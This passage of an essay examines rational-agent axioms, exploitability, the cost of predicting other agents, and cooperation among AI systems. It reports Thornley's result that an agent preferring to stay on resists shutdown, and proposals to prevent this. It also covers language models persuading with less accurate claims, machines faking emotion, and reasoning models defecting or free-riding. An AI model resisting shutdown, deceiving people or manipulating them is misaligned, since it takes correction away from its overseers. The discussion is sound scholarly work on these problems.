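Petersen (2023), in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences*, replies that an agent can secure such gains while its preferences stay incomplete. The agent compares whole plans instead of single trades. It discards any plan it ranks below another, picks freely among the rest, and avoids switching later to anything it would have discarded. Petersen proves that an agent following such a rule neither takes sure losses nor misses sure gains, even when it is uncertain what will happen.

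The planning system would discard "refuse both", since "accept both" is better for housing and for parks. It could still accept only the first proposal, only the second, or both. But whichever plan it picks, an observer could find an exchange rate between housing and parks that explains the choice. For example, accepting only the first is best for an agent that values a unit of housing more than three times as much as a unit of parks. A reader commenting on *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* objects on these grounds that the agent completes its preferences at the beginning and then acts like an ordinary maximiser.

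Petersen answers with the example of a mule that can't compare a bale of hay with a bucket of water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, anybody can predict where it will end up, but it was equally free to go to the water. Petersen proves that when agents meet choices they hadn't thought of, some gaps in their preferences always remain, however many choices they face.

Someone who sees only what the system does after choosing its plan may be unable to tell it from a maximiser. But the exchange rate they infer would reflect an arbitrary choice rather than anything the system values, and it would be a poor guide to what the system would do if it started again. Wentworth and Lorell's argument is therefore a good reason to expect capable agents to plan ahead and bargain internally, but a weaker reason to expect every capable agent to have one fixed scale of value.

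### Machines that break the axioms on purpose

Some researchers want machines to violate the axioms, often to make them easier to switch off. Thornley has proved that, under certain conditions, an agent that prefers the outcome it expects if it stays on will reliably try to stop people from pressing its off button. An agent with a preferential gap between staying on and shutting down lacks the preference that leads to this behaviour.

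*Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) also proposes giving up continuity. The proposed machine ranks options *lexicographically*, as a dictionary orders words, using the second consideration only to break ties on the first. No amount of useful work could then outweigh a shutdown instruction. Such an agent would pay a penny to avoid any chance of disobeying, however tiny. This is the closest thing to a money pump against it, and though it may be wasteful, it isn't a guaranteed loss.

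In *Absolutist AI*, Barrington (2023) proposes machines with absolute duties, such as a duty not to kill, and shows that they break independence. In Barrington's example, Ronnie is pointing a gun at Amber, and one of its 100 chambers is loaded. If the next chamber is loaded, pulling the trigger will kill Amber, but not pulling it will let many other people die. If it is empty, pulling the trigger only frightens her. Ronnie's duty forbids killing but allows a 1% risk of it. If 1,000 people would die, not pulling means ten expected deaths and pulling means 0.01, so Ronnie should pull. But if he knew whether the next chamber was loaded, he shouldn't pull in either case, because he would either violate his duty or frighten Amber for nothing.

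One odd consequence is that Ronnie should pay not to look in the gun, because the free information would lead him to a choice with far more expected deaths. Barrington argues that this isn't a failure by Ronnie's own standards, since someone with absolute duties doesn't judge actions only by their results. Training wouldn't necessarily remove the pattern either. If designers punish a system for taking a forbidden risk, even when it turns out well, the system earns the most reward by keeping to its duties.

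These designs may still perform worse at ordinary work. Thorstad (2026), in *Revisiting the shutdown problem*, doubts that existing arguments show the problem to be as hard as people fear, but concludes that technical solutions to it greatly reduce performance. If so, competition would push developers away from these designs and towards whatever sells, which would only sometimes be agents that satisfy the four axioms.

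### Everything maximises something

Rohin Shah raised a different problem in 2018, which *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) also discusses. Any behaviour maximises some utility function, such as one that assigns 1 to exactly what the agent does and 0 to everything else. By this test, a machine that does nothing is a perfect maximiser. So is the agent with the opera ticket, if it values having a theatre ticket at one o'clock, a cinema ticket at two and an opera ticket at three, because its $3 then paid for a sequence it valued.

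Either way of defining outcomes causes a problem for anyone who uses the exploitation argument to predict what machines will do. If an outcome includes the whole history of how the agent got there, every agent is a maximiser, so the conclusion can't be used to predict anything. The conclusion does rule out some behaviour if outcomes are just tickets and money, but then Thornley's agent is a counterexample. It may accept the egg with a fee on one occasion and refuse it on another, depending on what it has already turned down, and it never loses by doing so.

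The solution is to specify in advance which utility functions count. Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, try this in small simulated worlds with ten states and four actions. They compare random behaviour with behaviour that is nearly optimal for some randomly chosen reward, including *sparse* rewards, which only a few states or moves provide. The more likely an agent's behaviour is to be the nearly optimal kind rather than the random kind, the more goal-directed they consider the agent. Agents that could reach many states tended to score high, and agents that stayed put tended to score low, so the machine that does nothing no longer qualifies. But this method requires an assumption about what goals are like that doesn't follow from the axioms.

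### What consistency costs

Even if somebody settled on a sensible set of utility functions, conforming to one would still have to be worthwhile for a machine. The philosopher Adam Bales, whose argument Zhi-Xuan and colleagues also use, thinks the drawbacks are considerable and the benefits limited.

A money pump costs an agent money only if someone operates it. To do so, a dealer must know the agent's preferences, have the right goods and be willing to keep trading. Competition between dealers would also lower their fees. Someone who wants an agent's money can usually get it more easily by lying, making threats or knowing more about the stock market, and following the axioms doesn't prevent any of these. A cycle can also matter very little in practice. Company boards have kept voting even though majority preferences can be cyclic. For example, if three directors rank three plans as XYZ,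 YZX and ZXY, a majority prefers X to Y, Y to Z and Z to X.

Effort spent on removing inconsistencies could go into something else, such as learning about the stock market. A machine might also dislike the consistent version of itself. If it prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, a consistent version must give up at least one of those preferences. A version that preferred A to C would pay to swap C for A, which the original machine would consider a worse outcome.

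The largest obstacle may be computation. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues cite a 2022 result by the economist Modibo Camara, which shows that an agent can feasibly maximise some simple kinds of utility function, but that for a large class of others no feasible method makes choices that satisfy the axioms. An agent with one of these harder functions can either approximate it and accept some inconsistency, or be perfectly consistent about something simpler and give up even on approximating what it wanted.

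The second option can go wrong when items are worth more together than apart. Suppose a left shoe and a right shoe cost $3 each, are worth $10 as a pair, and are worth nothing separately. An agent that values each item on its own makes consistent choices that are easy to compute, but it never buys the shoes and so misses a gain of $4. It could easily check the value of one pair, but fifty items that might affect one another's value have about 10¹⁵ combinations. A rough rule such as "look for things that go together" would sometimes lead to inconsistent choices but still leave the agent better off.

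*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) also objects that a machine that considered only its utility function would have far too many plans to evaluate. But learned habits can narrow the search, as they do in game-playing programs.

Limited agents can meet a standard of unexploitability, at least for beliefs. In *Math for AI safety*, Levine (2026) describes *logical induction*, a method for assigning something like probabilities to mathematical statements before anyone has proved or disproved them. The agent sets a price for each statement, as if it were a share, and revises the prices as new proofs arrive. The method guarantees that no trader who uses a feasible amount of computing and risks a limited sum can make unlimited profits from those prices, though a trader with vastly more computing might. How consistent an agent needs to be therefore depends on who is trying to exploit it,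 much as efficiency in Yudkowsky's sense depends on the observer.

### Searching for something unknown

One contributor to an online forum on AI safety goes further, arguing that a superintelligence wouldn't even approximate a rational agent. A superintelligence ought to make new discoveries, so it must pursue goals whose results it can't know beforehand. A scientist looking for alien life, for example, might find a friendly civilisation, a hostile one or nothing. The scientist values these results very differently but has no basis for saying which is more likely. On this view, the scientist chooses to search without a coherent ranking, but isn't pursuing a dominated strategy.

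Most of this is compatible with maximising expected utility, since a maximiser will pull an unfamiliar lever to find out whether it gives a reward. An agent could also value discovery and so assign high utility to the search itself. The forum argument's objection is that any probabilities the scientist used would be arbitrary. But an agent that declines to settle on probabilities will typically be unable to compare some options, so its preferences are incomplete, and the argument becomes a version of Thornley's.

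The argument is stronger for discoveries that nobody has the concepts to describe. No agent can rank outcomes it has never thought of, and the axioms don't determine how it should extend its preferences when it thinks of new ones. A machine that keeps learning will have to extend its preferences repeatedly. It could still be consistent about everything it understands at any moment, which is enough to approximate a rational agent for most practical purposes.

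### Where the pressure is real

Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, models advanced machines as expected-utility maximisers but doubts that the threat of sure losses will make them so. The threat is most serious for machines that repeatedly trade the same few resources with strangers. Software is unusually exposed, because anyone who can get a copy can test it in private until they find a money pump that works on every other copy. An automated trading system with cyclic preferences over shares would soon lose its money. Preferential gaps would also be rare in such a system, because money is a natural common scale for comparing its options.

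The threat of exploitation is weakest for machines that do one bounded job at a time. Zhi-Xuan and colleagues point out that a tool can have consistent preferences within each task and no preference about which task it gets. They think this may be safer than giving it a single utility function for everything. An assistant that tried to maximise its total reward across all tasks would have a reason to steer people towards easy requests.

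An agent with feelings could be exploited through them. In Hoey and MacKinnon's simulation of the disappointing prize, the person gives the phone a two-thirds chance of being good when self-regard is high, and about 1% when it is equally low. Suppose a good phone is worth $100 and a bad one nothing. A dealer who could change the person's self-regard could flatter them, sell them the phone for $60, insult them and buy it back for $5. An artificial agent built this way would lose $55 each time, and its designers would soon have to fix it. They could stop self-regard from affecting what it will pay for phones and leave its other sentiments alone.

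## Whether greater computing power makes other agents predictable

A designer could protect a machine from flattery by removing its sentiments. Hoey and MacKinnon think the machine could not then keep track of the people around it, however fast it was. They say the number of combinations it would have to model is "factorial in the product" of the number of types of agent and the number of ways each type can behave.

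With ten types and ten behaviours, this is 100! (100 × 99 × 98 × … × 1), or about 10¹⁵⁸. Omohundro estimated the capacity of the visible universe at only 10¹²² operations. Hoey and MacKinnon also consider 150 types and 500 behaviours, for which the factorial is roughly a 1 followed by 333,000 zeros.

### Counting the combinations

A factorial counts the orders in which different things can be arranged. So 100! would be the right number if a model needed a separate entry for every order of the hundred pairings of type and behaviour, with each pairing occurring exactly once. Hoey and MacKinnon don't explain why a model would need that.

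A more natural count is the number of combinations of behaviour possible at one moment in a group with one member of each type. Ten members with ten behaviours each have 10¹⁰ combinations, which a computer could list fairly quickly, but 150 members with 500 behaviours each have about 10⁴⁰⁵, too many for any computer to list. The growth comes mainly from the number of agents. Garrido-Merchán (2026) notes in *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* that with five actions per agent, two agents have 25 joint actions, ten have about 9.8 million, and twenty have about 95 trillion.

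But a machine needs the full list only if no entry can be worked out from the others. Suppose it stores, for each behaviour and each ordered pair of types, the probability that somebody of the first type will behave that way towards somebody of the second. Ten types and ten behaviours then need 1,000 numbers. The larger case, with 150 types and 500 behaviours, needs 150 × 150 × 500 = 11.25 million numbers, which take up about 45 megabytes. Large language models store thousands of times as many.

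This smaller model assumes that what a nurse says to a doctor doesn't depend on who is listening or on what happened a minute ago, but a real nurse might contradict a doctor in the corridor and never in front of a patient. Allowing for one listener multiplies the table by 150, to about 1.7 billion numbers, and allowing for two brings it to about 250 billion. Most of those entries would be similar, because an audience probably affects many pairs of people in similar ways, and a model that learned the pattern wouldn't have to store them all. How large an explicit model has to be therefore depends on how irregular social life is, and Hoey and MacKinnon's count assumes there are no such patterns.

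Large groups can even be easier to deal with than small ones. If the members are interchangeable, an agent only needs to track how many are in each state. For example, a driver choosing between two roads needs to know how crowded each one is, but not who is on it. Garrido-Merchán reviews the theory of these *mean-field* models. If everyone in a group of n agents follows a strategy that is best against the averaged crowd, nobody can gain more than about C/√n by doing something else, where C is a constant that depends on the problem. Leaving out C, this limit is 0.01 for ten thousand drivers and 0.22 for twenty people on a ward, so the ward is harder to model, especially since its members aren't interchangeable.

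### Planning for several agents at once

Computer scientists have proved that some problems involving several agents are intractable. Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013), in *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, studied teams whose members share a goal but see different things, such as two robots pushing a box without time to talk. The planner must tell each robot in advance what to do after every sequence of observations it might make. Garrido-Merchán counts about 2 million possible plans for three steps, and 5 × 10¹⁰² for five, for an agent with two possible actions and two possible observations at each step.

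Bernstein and colleagues' proof uses a puzzle about covering a square grid with tiles, where only certain tiles may lie next to each other. In their game, each of two agents sees one randomly chosen square and names a tile for it without knowing the other's square. They lose a point if the two choices couldn't both belong to one correct tiling, for example because the squares are neighbours and the tiles clash. The agents can be sure of never losing a point only if they have already agreed on a correct tiling of the entire grid. That plan can be enormous even when the game has a short description. If the grid is about a million squares wide, 80 coin flips are enough to pick the two squares, but the tiling covers about a trillion.

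So no algorithm can solve every such planning problem in time that grows only as a fixed power of the problem's size. Unlike many results about hard problems, this one doesn't depend on an unproved conjecture. Bernstein and colleagues add that the worst cases most likely take doubly exponential time, which means that each small increase in the problem's size roughly squares the time needed.

A *Nash equilibrium* is a set of strategies from which no player can gain by switching alone. Every finite game has at least one. Garrido-Merchán recounts that Constantinos Daskalakis and colleagues proved in 2009 that finding one is hard in games with three or more players, and that Xi Chen and colleagues proved the same for two. "Hard" here means that the problem belongs to a group for which nobody knows a fast general method, and most researchers think none exists. Some games are exceptions, including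 two-player games in which one side's gain is always the other's loss.

These results, like those on planning in partly hidden worlds, concern the hardest cases, and particular kinds of problem can be much easier. *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems* (Goldman and Zilberstein, 2011) gives algorithms that quickly find the best plan for some useful classes of team problem in which the agents work towards set goals. A hospital ward may contain problems as hard as the tiling game, but nobody has shown that its everyday problems are that hard.

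Computational hardness limits all players equally. If no one can compute the equilibrium of a complicated game, the other players probably aren't following it, and a machine would predict them better by studying how they behave.

The computational hardness of predicting other agents does not favour emotion over other shortcuts either. Summarising each person in three numbers replaces the hard problem with an easier one and leaves the original unsolved. Two BayesAct agents playing the tiling game would still need a correct tiling to be sure of never losing a point. If such agents do well on a ward, it is because a rough answer is good enough there, so other rough methods might also do well.

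Emotional signals don't remove the difficulty either. Goldman and Zilberstein found that letting the agents communicate left the worst-case difficulty unchanged in every class of problem they considered. A channel that shared everything each agent sees with all the others would turn the team's problem into one for a single planner, as Garrido-Merchán points out. That problem is easier, though still hard, but an emotional signal such as a frown carries far less information than such a channel would.

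### Predicting an equal

Even an agent with unlimited computing power can have trouble predicting another agent that has it too. Each could try to predict the other by running a copy of its program. But the copy would start running a copy of the first agent, which would run a copy of the second, and so on forever. Making both agents faster would let them run more of these nested copies, but they still wouldn't reach a prediction.

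A Bayesian agent can try to learn another agent's strategy instead of simulating it. It lists the strategies the other agent might be using, gives each a probability, and updates these probabilities during the game. In 1993 the game theorists Ehud Kalai and Ehud Lehrer proved that this works in infinitely repeated games if each player gives some positive probability to the strategies the others are actually using, a condition they called a *grain of truth*. Players who meet this condition and always choose the best action given their beliefs end up close to a Nash equilibrium.

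The condition is very hard to meet. *A Formal Solution to the Grain of Truth Problem* (Leike, Taylor and Fallenstein, 2016) illustrates this with a repeated prisoner's dilemma. Every strategy on the players' lists cooperates until a certain round, or until the other player defects, and then defects forever. The best reply to any mixture of these strategies is another of the same kind, so both players have a grain of truth. If the lists also include tit-for-tat, which copies the other player's last move, the best reply may no longer be on the list, and adding it creates the need for a further one. An agent usually has to be more powerful than any strategy it can list, so two agents usually can't both list each other.

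Leike and colleagues avoid this problem with a *reflective oracle*, an imaginary device that answers questions about how likely a program is to produce a given output, even if the program uses the same device. Suppose a program uses the oracle to check whether its own output is more likely to be 1 or 0, then outputs whichever the oracle gave as less likely. If the oracle always gave the same answer, that answer would be false. It therefore picks between the two answers at random, with equal probability. The program then outputs 1 and 0 equally often, so neither is more likely and the oracle's answers are not false. Agents with access to the oracle can follow any strategy that an ordinary program could, as well as the best replies to their beliefs about all these strategies. Two ideally rational agents can then learn to predict each other.

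As with the modified version of AIXI, a real computer can only approximate such an oracle, and nobody can tell when the approximation is good enough.

Players who don't already know which game they are in may also fail to learn. In matching pennies, each of two players shows one side of a coin, and the first player wins if the sides match. Leike and colleagues describe a first player that repeats heads, heads, tails and a second that always shows heads. The second loses two rounds in three, though it could win every round by learning the pattern. It began with a strong belief that departing from its routine would probably mean getting nothing ever again, so it never collects the evidence that would correct this belief. The first player could win every round by always showing heads, but it keeps to its pattern for the same reason. Each is making the best choice by its own beliefs. Agents that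 sometimes act on a randomly chosen hypothesis explore enough to avoid this problem.

In *Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games*, Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues (2025) gave a full proof for Kalai and Lehrer's original case, which they say the 2016 paper lacked. In their solution, all the players consult the same oracle, which provides one consistent set of beliefs about everyone's reasoning, and each player can rely on the others to use it. So even perfect reasoners in this solution need a shared oracle to predict one another.

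Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025) suggest a practical counterpart in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*. A neural network trained on records of agents predicting one another can predict immediately, without simulating anyone. It could also reason a few levels deep about what each agent expects the other to expect. They point out that this extra reasoning adds computation but no new information, so it helps a flawed predictor but would be useless to a perfect one.

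Their agents also predict their own actions, so an agent's own choice is a clue to what similar agents will do. Two things count as similar to the extent that describing them together takes less space than describing them separately. Two copies of a 100-gigabyte program take barely more than 100 gigabytes to describe together, which is close to the largest possible saving. A machine may therefore find its own copies fairly easy to predict even though they are just as powerful. A joint description of the machine and a frightened patient would save much less, so the machine would have to learn about the patient mainly from evidence.

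### What nobody has observed

Some of the evidence needed to predict other agents doesn't exist. In *A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence*, Dominitz and Manski (2025) discuss uncertainty that collecting more data of the same kind doesn't reduce. In an American election poll from May 2024, 54.4% of respondents supported Donald Trump, but fewer than 1.4% of the people contacted had responded. If nothing is known about the rest, his true support could have been anywhere from 0.7% to 99.4%. Contacting ten times as many people wouldn't narrow that range if the response rate stayed the same.

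Only a different kind of data or an assumption can narrow it. Pollsters usually assume that people who don't respond resemble similar people who do, which in this simple case gives exactly 54.4%. A weaker assumption, that the two groups differ by at most five percentage points, gives a range from about 49.5% to 59.3%, which is too wide to tell whether he had a majority. Dominitz and Manski stress that stronger assumptions make conclusions more definite but less credible.

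The same thing can happen on a ward where nurses ask patients about missed meals only if the patients seem talkative. The records may contain thousands of friendly replies but no evidence of how quiet patients would react. A machine then has to decide whether to ask a quiet patient. Asking is worth 10 if the patient welcomes the question and −4 if the patient resents it, and keeping silent is worth 2 either way.

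An agent that guards against the worst result keeps silent. Another reasonable rule is to minimise the largest possible regret, which is the gap between what the agent gets and the best it could have got. An agent following that rule should ask, because asking risks a regret of 6 and silence risks 8. An expected-utility maximiser asks if it thinks the chance of a welcome is above 3 in 7, but the records don't supply that probability. A faster machine can work out all three answers sooner, but it still has to choose among the rules. Dominitz and Manski say that decision theory does not single out any of them as the most intelligent.

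Dominitz and Manski doubt that AI of the current type will handle missing data better than people do, mainly because published machine-learning methods tend to assume that the missing data resemble the observed data. This is a fair criticism of those methods, but it is weaker as a forecast, because a capable machine could notice the gap and question a few randomly chosen patients who had not responded. They also allow that AI may someday find a better approach.

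Sentiment can also fill the gap, but it is another assumption. A machine that treats a quiet patient according to how people feel about patients in general is doing much the same thing as the pollsters. Its guess is quick and may be right, but the speed isn't evidence that the guess is right.

### Whether the summary has to be affective

A machine on the ward will still need to summarise people, since it can't model every dependence among them. BayesAct uses three numbers for each of 150 types and 500 behaviours, which makes 1,950 numbers plus a rule for combining them, instead of the 11.25 million in the table of pairs. But using thirty numbers for each would take only 19,500, and the machine could be trained to find the thirty that best predicted what people do. Limited memory wouldn't force it to stop at three, or to use dimensions that came from ratings of feeling. It might well rediscover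 something like goodness, because people treat those they like differently from those they don't, but it would keep that dimension only as far as it improved the predictions.

The best reply is that a private summary can't coordinate a group, however accurate it is. Hoey and MacKinnon give the example of a culture in which everyone expects good people to do good things. Its members rarely need to consider good people doing bad things, so each can use a simpler model. They insist that this simplification depends on everyone sharing the same expectations. Shared expectations also make the group more predictable, because people tend to do what others expect of them.

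Suppose two hospital robots meet at a narrow door. If one goes and the other waits, the first gets 3 and the second gets 1. If both wait, both get 0, and if both go, they collide and each loses 10. If nothing distinguishes them, the only equilibrium in which both follow the same rule is for each to go with probability 3/14, which gives each about 0.21 on average. More computing power wouldn't raise that figure, but if both can see a light that picks one of them at random to go, each gets 2 on average. A shared signal can also make an equilibrium easier to compute. Garrido-Merchán notes that when each player can receive an instruction through such a signal, a standard and fairly fast method finds an equilibrium for any game whose payoffs are written out in full.

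A shared ranking by power could do the same job as the light. If both robots rank a doctor's robot above a porter's, the porter's robot waits. Comparing serial numbers would work equally well, because the robots only need to use the same rule, and machines can share a rule by copying a file. They could share a learned summary of thirty numbers in the same way, without emotional signals to keep it aligned.

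People can't transfer information directly between their minds, and the rough understanding they already share is largely emotional. A robot that meets a nurse at a door therefore has to know how the nurse will interpret the situation.

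## Whether cooperation needs emotional ties

Two robots meeting at a narrow door both want to avoid a collision, so any shared rule will work. Cooperation is harder when one agent can gain by cheating the other, because it may predict its partner perfectly and still have a reason to cheat. Hoey and MacKinnon think groups overcome this problem through shared feelings, which emotional signals keep aligned. Their argument applies to machines only if feelings produce cooperation and the alternatives available to machines are worse.

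### Why a self-interested player defects

In a *prisoner's dilemma*, two players each choose to cooperate or defect without knowing what the other will choose. Suppose each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the cooperator gets 0. Defecting therefore earns a player 5 points instead of 3 if the other cooperates, and 1 instead of 0 if the other defects. A player that cares only about its own points should defect either way, so two such players get 1 point each when they could have had 3.

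Extra computing power doesn't lead the players to cooperate, because both have already solved their problem correctly. A player who cares about the pair's total does have a reason to cooperate, since cooperating raises that total from 5 to 6 if the other player cooperates and from 2 to 5 if the other defects.

### How feelings could change the choice

One simple way to add feeling is to assume that cheating a cooperative partner causes guilt as bad as losing 3 points. Cheating is then worth 5 − 3 = 2, less than the 3 points for cooperating, but defecting is still better against a partner who defects. If p is the probability that the partner will cooperate, cooperating is worth 3p and defecting is worth 2p + (1 − p), so the player should cooperate only if p is above ½. Each player therefore needs some evidence that the other would feel guilty too, which a smile or a friendly tone might provide.

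The BayesAct agents in Asghar and Hoey's prisoner's dilemma face no such penalty and favour actions that suit their identities. An agent with the identity of a friend still leans towards cooperating when it meets a scrooge, by trying to reform the scrooge or lending them money. A scrooge who meets a friend looks away and defects. The friend's tendency to cooperate is fairly weak, because glaring at the scrooge, which would put the friend halfway between cooperating and defecting, has a deflection (a measure of how badly an action fits the identities) of 6.0, compared with 4.6 for the most fitting action.

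In the same simulations, a BayesAct agent whose partner always cooperated usually began by cooperating and then started to defect. This complicates the social argument, because emotion started the cooperation but didn't protect a partner who never retaliated. Cooperation also depended on emotional signals arriving intact. In the game where two robots try to meet, random errors in their observations of each other's positions and signals cut the rate of successful meetings from 91% to 6%.

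### Emotions as commitments

In *Passions Within Reason* (1988), the economist Robert Frank gave a stronger account of how feelings help. In one of his examples, Jones owns a $200 briefcase. If Smith steals it, Jones can get it back only by spending a day in court and losing $300 in earnings. A thief who knows that Jones is coolly rational can safely take the briefcase. If everyone knows that theft would make Jones angry enough to go to court anyway, nobody steals it, and Jones never loses the $300.

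Guilt can do the same for trust. Someone who would feel too guilty to cheat is a valuable partner, as long as other people can recognise this in advance. Frank thought they often can, because blushes and some facial movements are hard to produce at will. In a 1993 experiment, Frank, Thomas Gilovich and Dennis Regan had small groups of strangers talk for half an hour and then play a single prisoner's dilemma. Players defected about 26% of the time. When they predicted that someone would defect, they were right about 57% of the time, more than twice as often as chance. The players could make promises while they talked, so they may have relied on words as much as faces.

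Frank didn't expect honest people to drive out the fakers. With the payoffs above, suppose that a careful check of a stranger's character always works but lowers the checker's score by 0.6 points. A trustworthy player who checks can find a trustworthy partner and net 2.4. One who doesn't check gets 3 from each trustworthy partner and 0 from each faker, which also averages 2.4 when 80% of the population is trustworthy. Above 80%, players do better without checking, so fakers do well and multiply. Below 80%, everybody checks, and the fakers can play only one another.

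### A machine that fakes its feelings

Hoey and MacKinnon would expect others to sense something wrong with a calculating agent that faked its emotional signals, and to shun it. Recent evidence makes it doubtful that people would notice. In 2025, Katja Schlegel and colleagues gave six language models five tests of emotional intelligence, which included questions about what someone in a given situation probably feels. The models averaged 81%, compared with 56% for human test-takers. Also in 2025, Cameron Jones and Benjamin Bergen had people chat with a person and a machine at the same time for five minutes, then decide which was which. Participants judged GPT-4.5 to be the human 73% of the time when it was instructed to adopt a humanlike persona.

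Kobi Hackenburg and colleagues (2025) tested the political persuasiveness of 19 models on nearly 77,000 people. Extra training made models up to 51% more persuasive. The most persuasive models differed mainly in making more factual claims, and those claims tended to be less accurate. A machine may therefore be able to persuade people without imitating emotion.

Most of these conversations were short, whereas Hoey and MacKinnon's reply concerns what a group notices over time. But even a group with more time may notice little, since a language model can produce the same warm words whatever it does next.

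In nine studies with more than 6,000 participants, Matan Rubin and colleagues (2025) found that people rated sympathetic replies as less empathic and less supportive if they believed an AI had written them. This offers some protection against a machine that fakes emotion, if the machine has to identify itself. But because the lower ratings come from the label rather than from any flaw in the reply, people would discount a BayesAct agent's sincere signals just as much.

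Shunning is a more promising defence, but it would also work on a machine without feelings. Suppose a machine meets a new partner each round and earns 3 points by cooperating. Faking friendliness and then defecting earns it 5, but each time there is a probability q that the group finds out and nobody plays with it again. If it values each round at 0.9 times the one before, always cooperating is worth 3/(1 − 0.9) = 30 points. Always faking is worth 5/(1 − 0.9(1 − q)), which drops below 30 once q exceeds about 7%. If it valued each round only half as much as the last, it would keep faking unless q exceeded two thirds. A selfish machine would therefore cooperate in a group that caught defectors often enough, provided that it cared enough about the future and couldn't return under another name.

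Machines can also encounter false displays of emotion. In *Reputation, Strategy, and Emotion Effects on Generative AI Cooperation*, de Melo, Feng and colleagues (2026) had language models play 20 rounds of a prisoner's dilemma against scripted partners to see how the models respond to faces. After each round, the model saw a picture of its partner's face. Some partners looked happy after mutual cooperation and regretful after cheating, and others did the opposite. The researchers varied the faces separately from the partner's strategy, so some partners looked regretful but kept cheating.

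Three older models, including GPT-4o, cooperated about 55% of the time with partners who showed the cooperative faces and 44% with those who showed the competitive ones. Three newer models that reason before answering cooperated 91% of the time with generous partners and 18% with exploitative ones. Overall, the faces made no significant difference to the newer models. In one game, Claude 4.6 described its partner's regretful look as encouraging but defected because the partner had just defected. Faces still had some influence when the other evidence conflicted, as when a partner with a bad reputation played generously. The newer models resisted false faces mainly because they attended to what their partners had done.

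### Cooperation by other means

If two players expect to meet again, even a selfish one may have a reason to cooperate. Suppose both follow the rule "cooperate until the other defects, then defect forever", and each values every round at δ times the one before. Cooperating throughout brings 3 points a round, which is worth 3/(1 − δ) in total. Defecting now brings 5 points and then 1 in every later round, which is worth 5 + δ/(1 − δ). Cooperating is at least as good when δ is 0.5 or more. At δ = 0.6, cooperating is worth 7.5 and defecting is worth 6.5.

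Cooperation under more forgiving rules requires more patient players. Against tit-for-tat, a player could alternate between defecting and cooperating, and steady cooperation does at least as well only if δ is at least ⅔. Repetition also supports cooperation only if players recognise each other, see what the other did and don't know which round is the last. If they know, a selfish player will defect in the last round, so it has nothing to lose by defecting in the round before, and so on back to the start. In de Melo and colleagues' experiment, GPT-5.2 always defected against generous partners in the final round, while Claude 4.6 always cooperated with them.

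A contract can secure cooperation even in a single meeting by changing the payoffs. The players could agree that anyone who defects against a cooperator must give the cooperator 3 points. Defecting against a cooperator then earns 2 instead of 5, and cooperating with a defector earns 3 instead of 0, so cooperating is better whatever the other player does. This requires someone who can verify what happened and enforce the transfer, and one party must be able to compensate the other.

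A trusted mediator can achieve the same result without any payment. It announces in advance that it will cooperate for both players if both hire it, and defect for its client if only one does. Hiring it is never worse than defecting, and two players who hire it get 3 points each.

Douglas Hofstadter thought ideal reasoners could cooperate without any of these arrangements. His argument appears in the column that Hoey and MacKinnon cite for the word "superintelligence", although it works against their claim that cooperation needs feeling. He argued that two perfect reasoners facing the same problem must reach the same answer, so they can only get 3 points each or 1 point each, and both will see that cooperating is better. He called this *superrationality*. Hofstadter invited twenty friends to make one choice, to be played against each of the other nineteen, with the same payoffs in dollars.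 Fourteen defected and won $43 each, while the six who cooperated won $15 each. If all twenty had cooperated, each would have won $57.

Superrationality requires good evidence that the other player reasons in the same way. Suppose two players make the same choice with probability r, and each treats its own choice as a clue to the other's. Cooperating is then worth 3r and defecting is worth r + 5(1 − r), so cooperating is better only if r exceeds 5/7, or about 71%. Many decision theorists reject this reasoning because one player's choice doesn't cause the other's. The reasoning is most plausible when the players are copies of the same program.

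Programs may also be able to inspect each other. In *Program Equilibrium* (2004), the computer scientist Moshe Tennenholtz considered players who each submit a program that can read the other program's code. One program cooperates if the other's text is identical to its own and defects otherwise. If both players submit this program, each gets 3. If one player submits a cheating version instead, that player gets 1. But an extra space in one program's text would prevent cooperation.

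Caspar Oesterheld's *Robust Program Equilibrium* (2019) describes a more tolerant program. With a small probability, such as 5%, it cooperates unconditionally. Otherwise it runs the other program and copies the result. Two such programs would simulate each other forever without the 5% chance, which ends the chain after 20 runs on average. They always cooperate with each other, while a program that always defects gets only 0.05 × 5 + 0.95 × 1 = 1.2 points against one of them.

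This approach requires each player to see the other's real code and to be sure that nobody will replace it. Machines can meet these conditions much more easily than people can. But a language model's behaviour depends on billions of learned numbers, and nobody can reliably tell from those numbers whether it will keep an agreement.

*CoopEval* (Tewolde, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) proves that repetition, reputation, mediators and contracts can each make cooperation stable among selfish players, but none of these methods guarantees it. It is also stable for everyone to reject any contract and defect, so players still need a reason to expect cooperation. Shared sentiment or a published convention could give them one.

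### Language models in social dilemmas

Two studies from 2025 suggested that reasoning makes language models more selfish. *Spontaneous Giving and Calculated Greed in Language Models* (Li and Shirado, 2025) used a *public goods game*, which resembles a prisoner's dilemma for a group. Each of four players can keep 100 points or put them in a pot. The pot doubles and everyone gets an equal share, so a player who contributes 100 points gets only 50 back, but each of the others gains 50 too.

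GPT-4o contributed in 96 of 100 trials. When the researchers made it write out 15 steps of reasoning first, it contributed in only 33%. They also compared models that answer directly with related models that reason first:

| Answers directly | Contributed | Reasons first | Contributed |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 96% | o1 | 20% |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash | 100% | Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 2% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 23% | DeepSeek-R1 | 0% |
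| Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 99% | The same, with extended thinking | 93% |

Li and Shirado then had groups play ten rounds. Groups of four GPT-4o players earned 3,932 points on average, and groups of four o1 players earned 740. In mixed groups, o1 earned more than its GPT-4o partners by free-riding on their contributions, but groups with more o1 players earned less overall.

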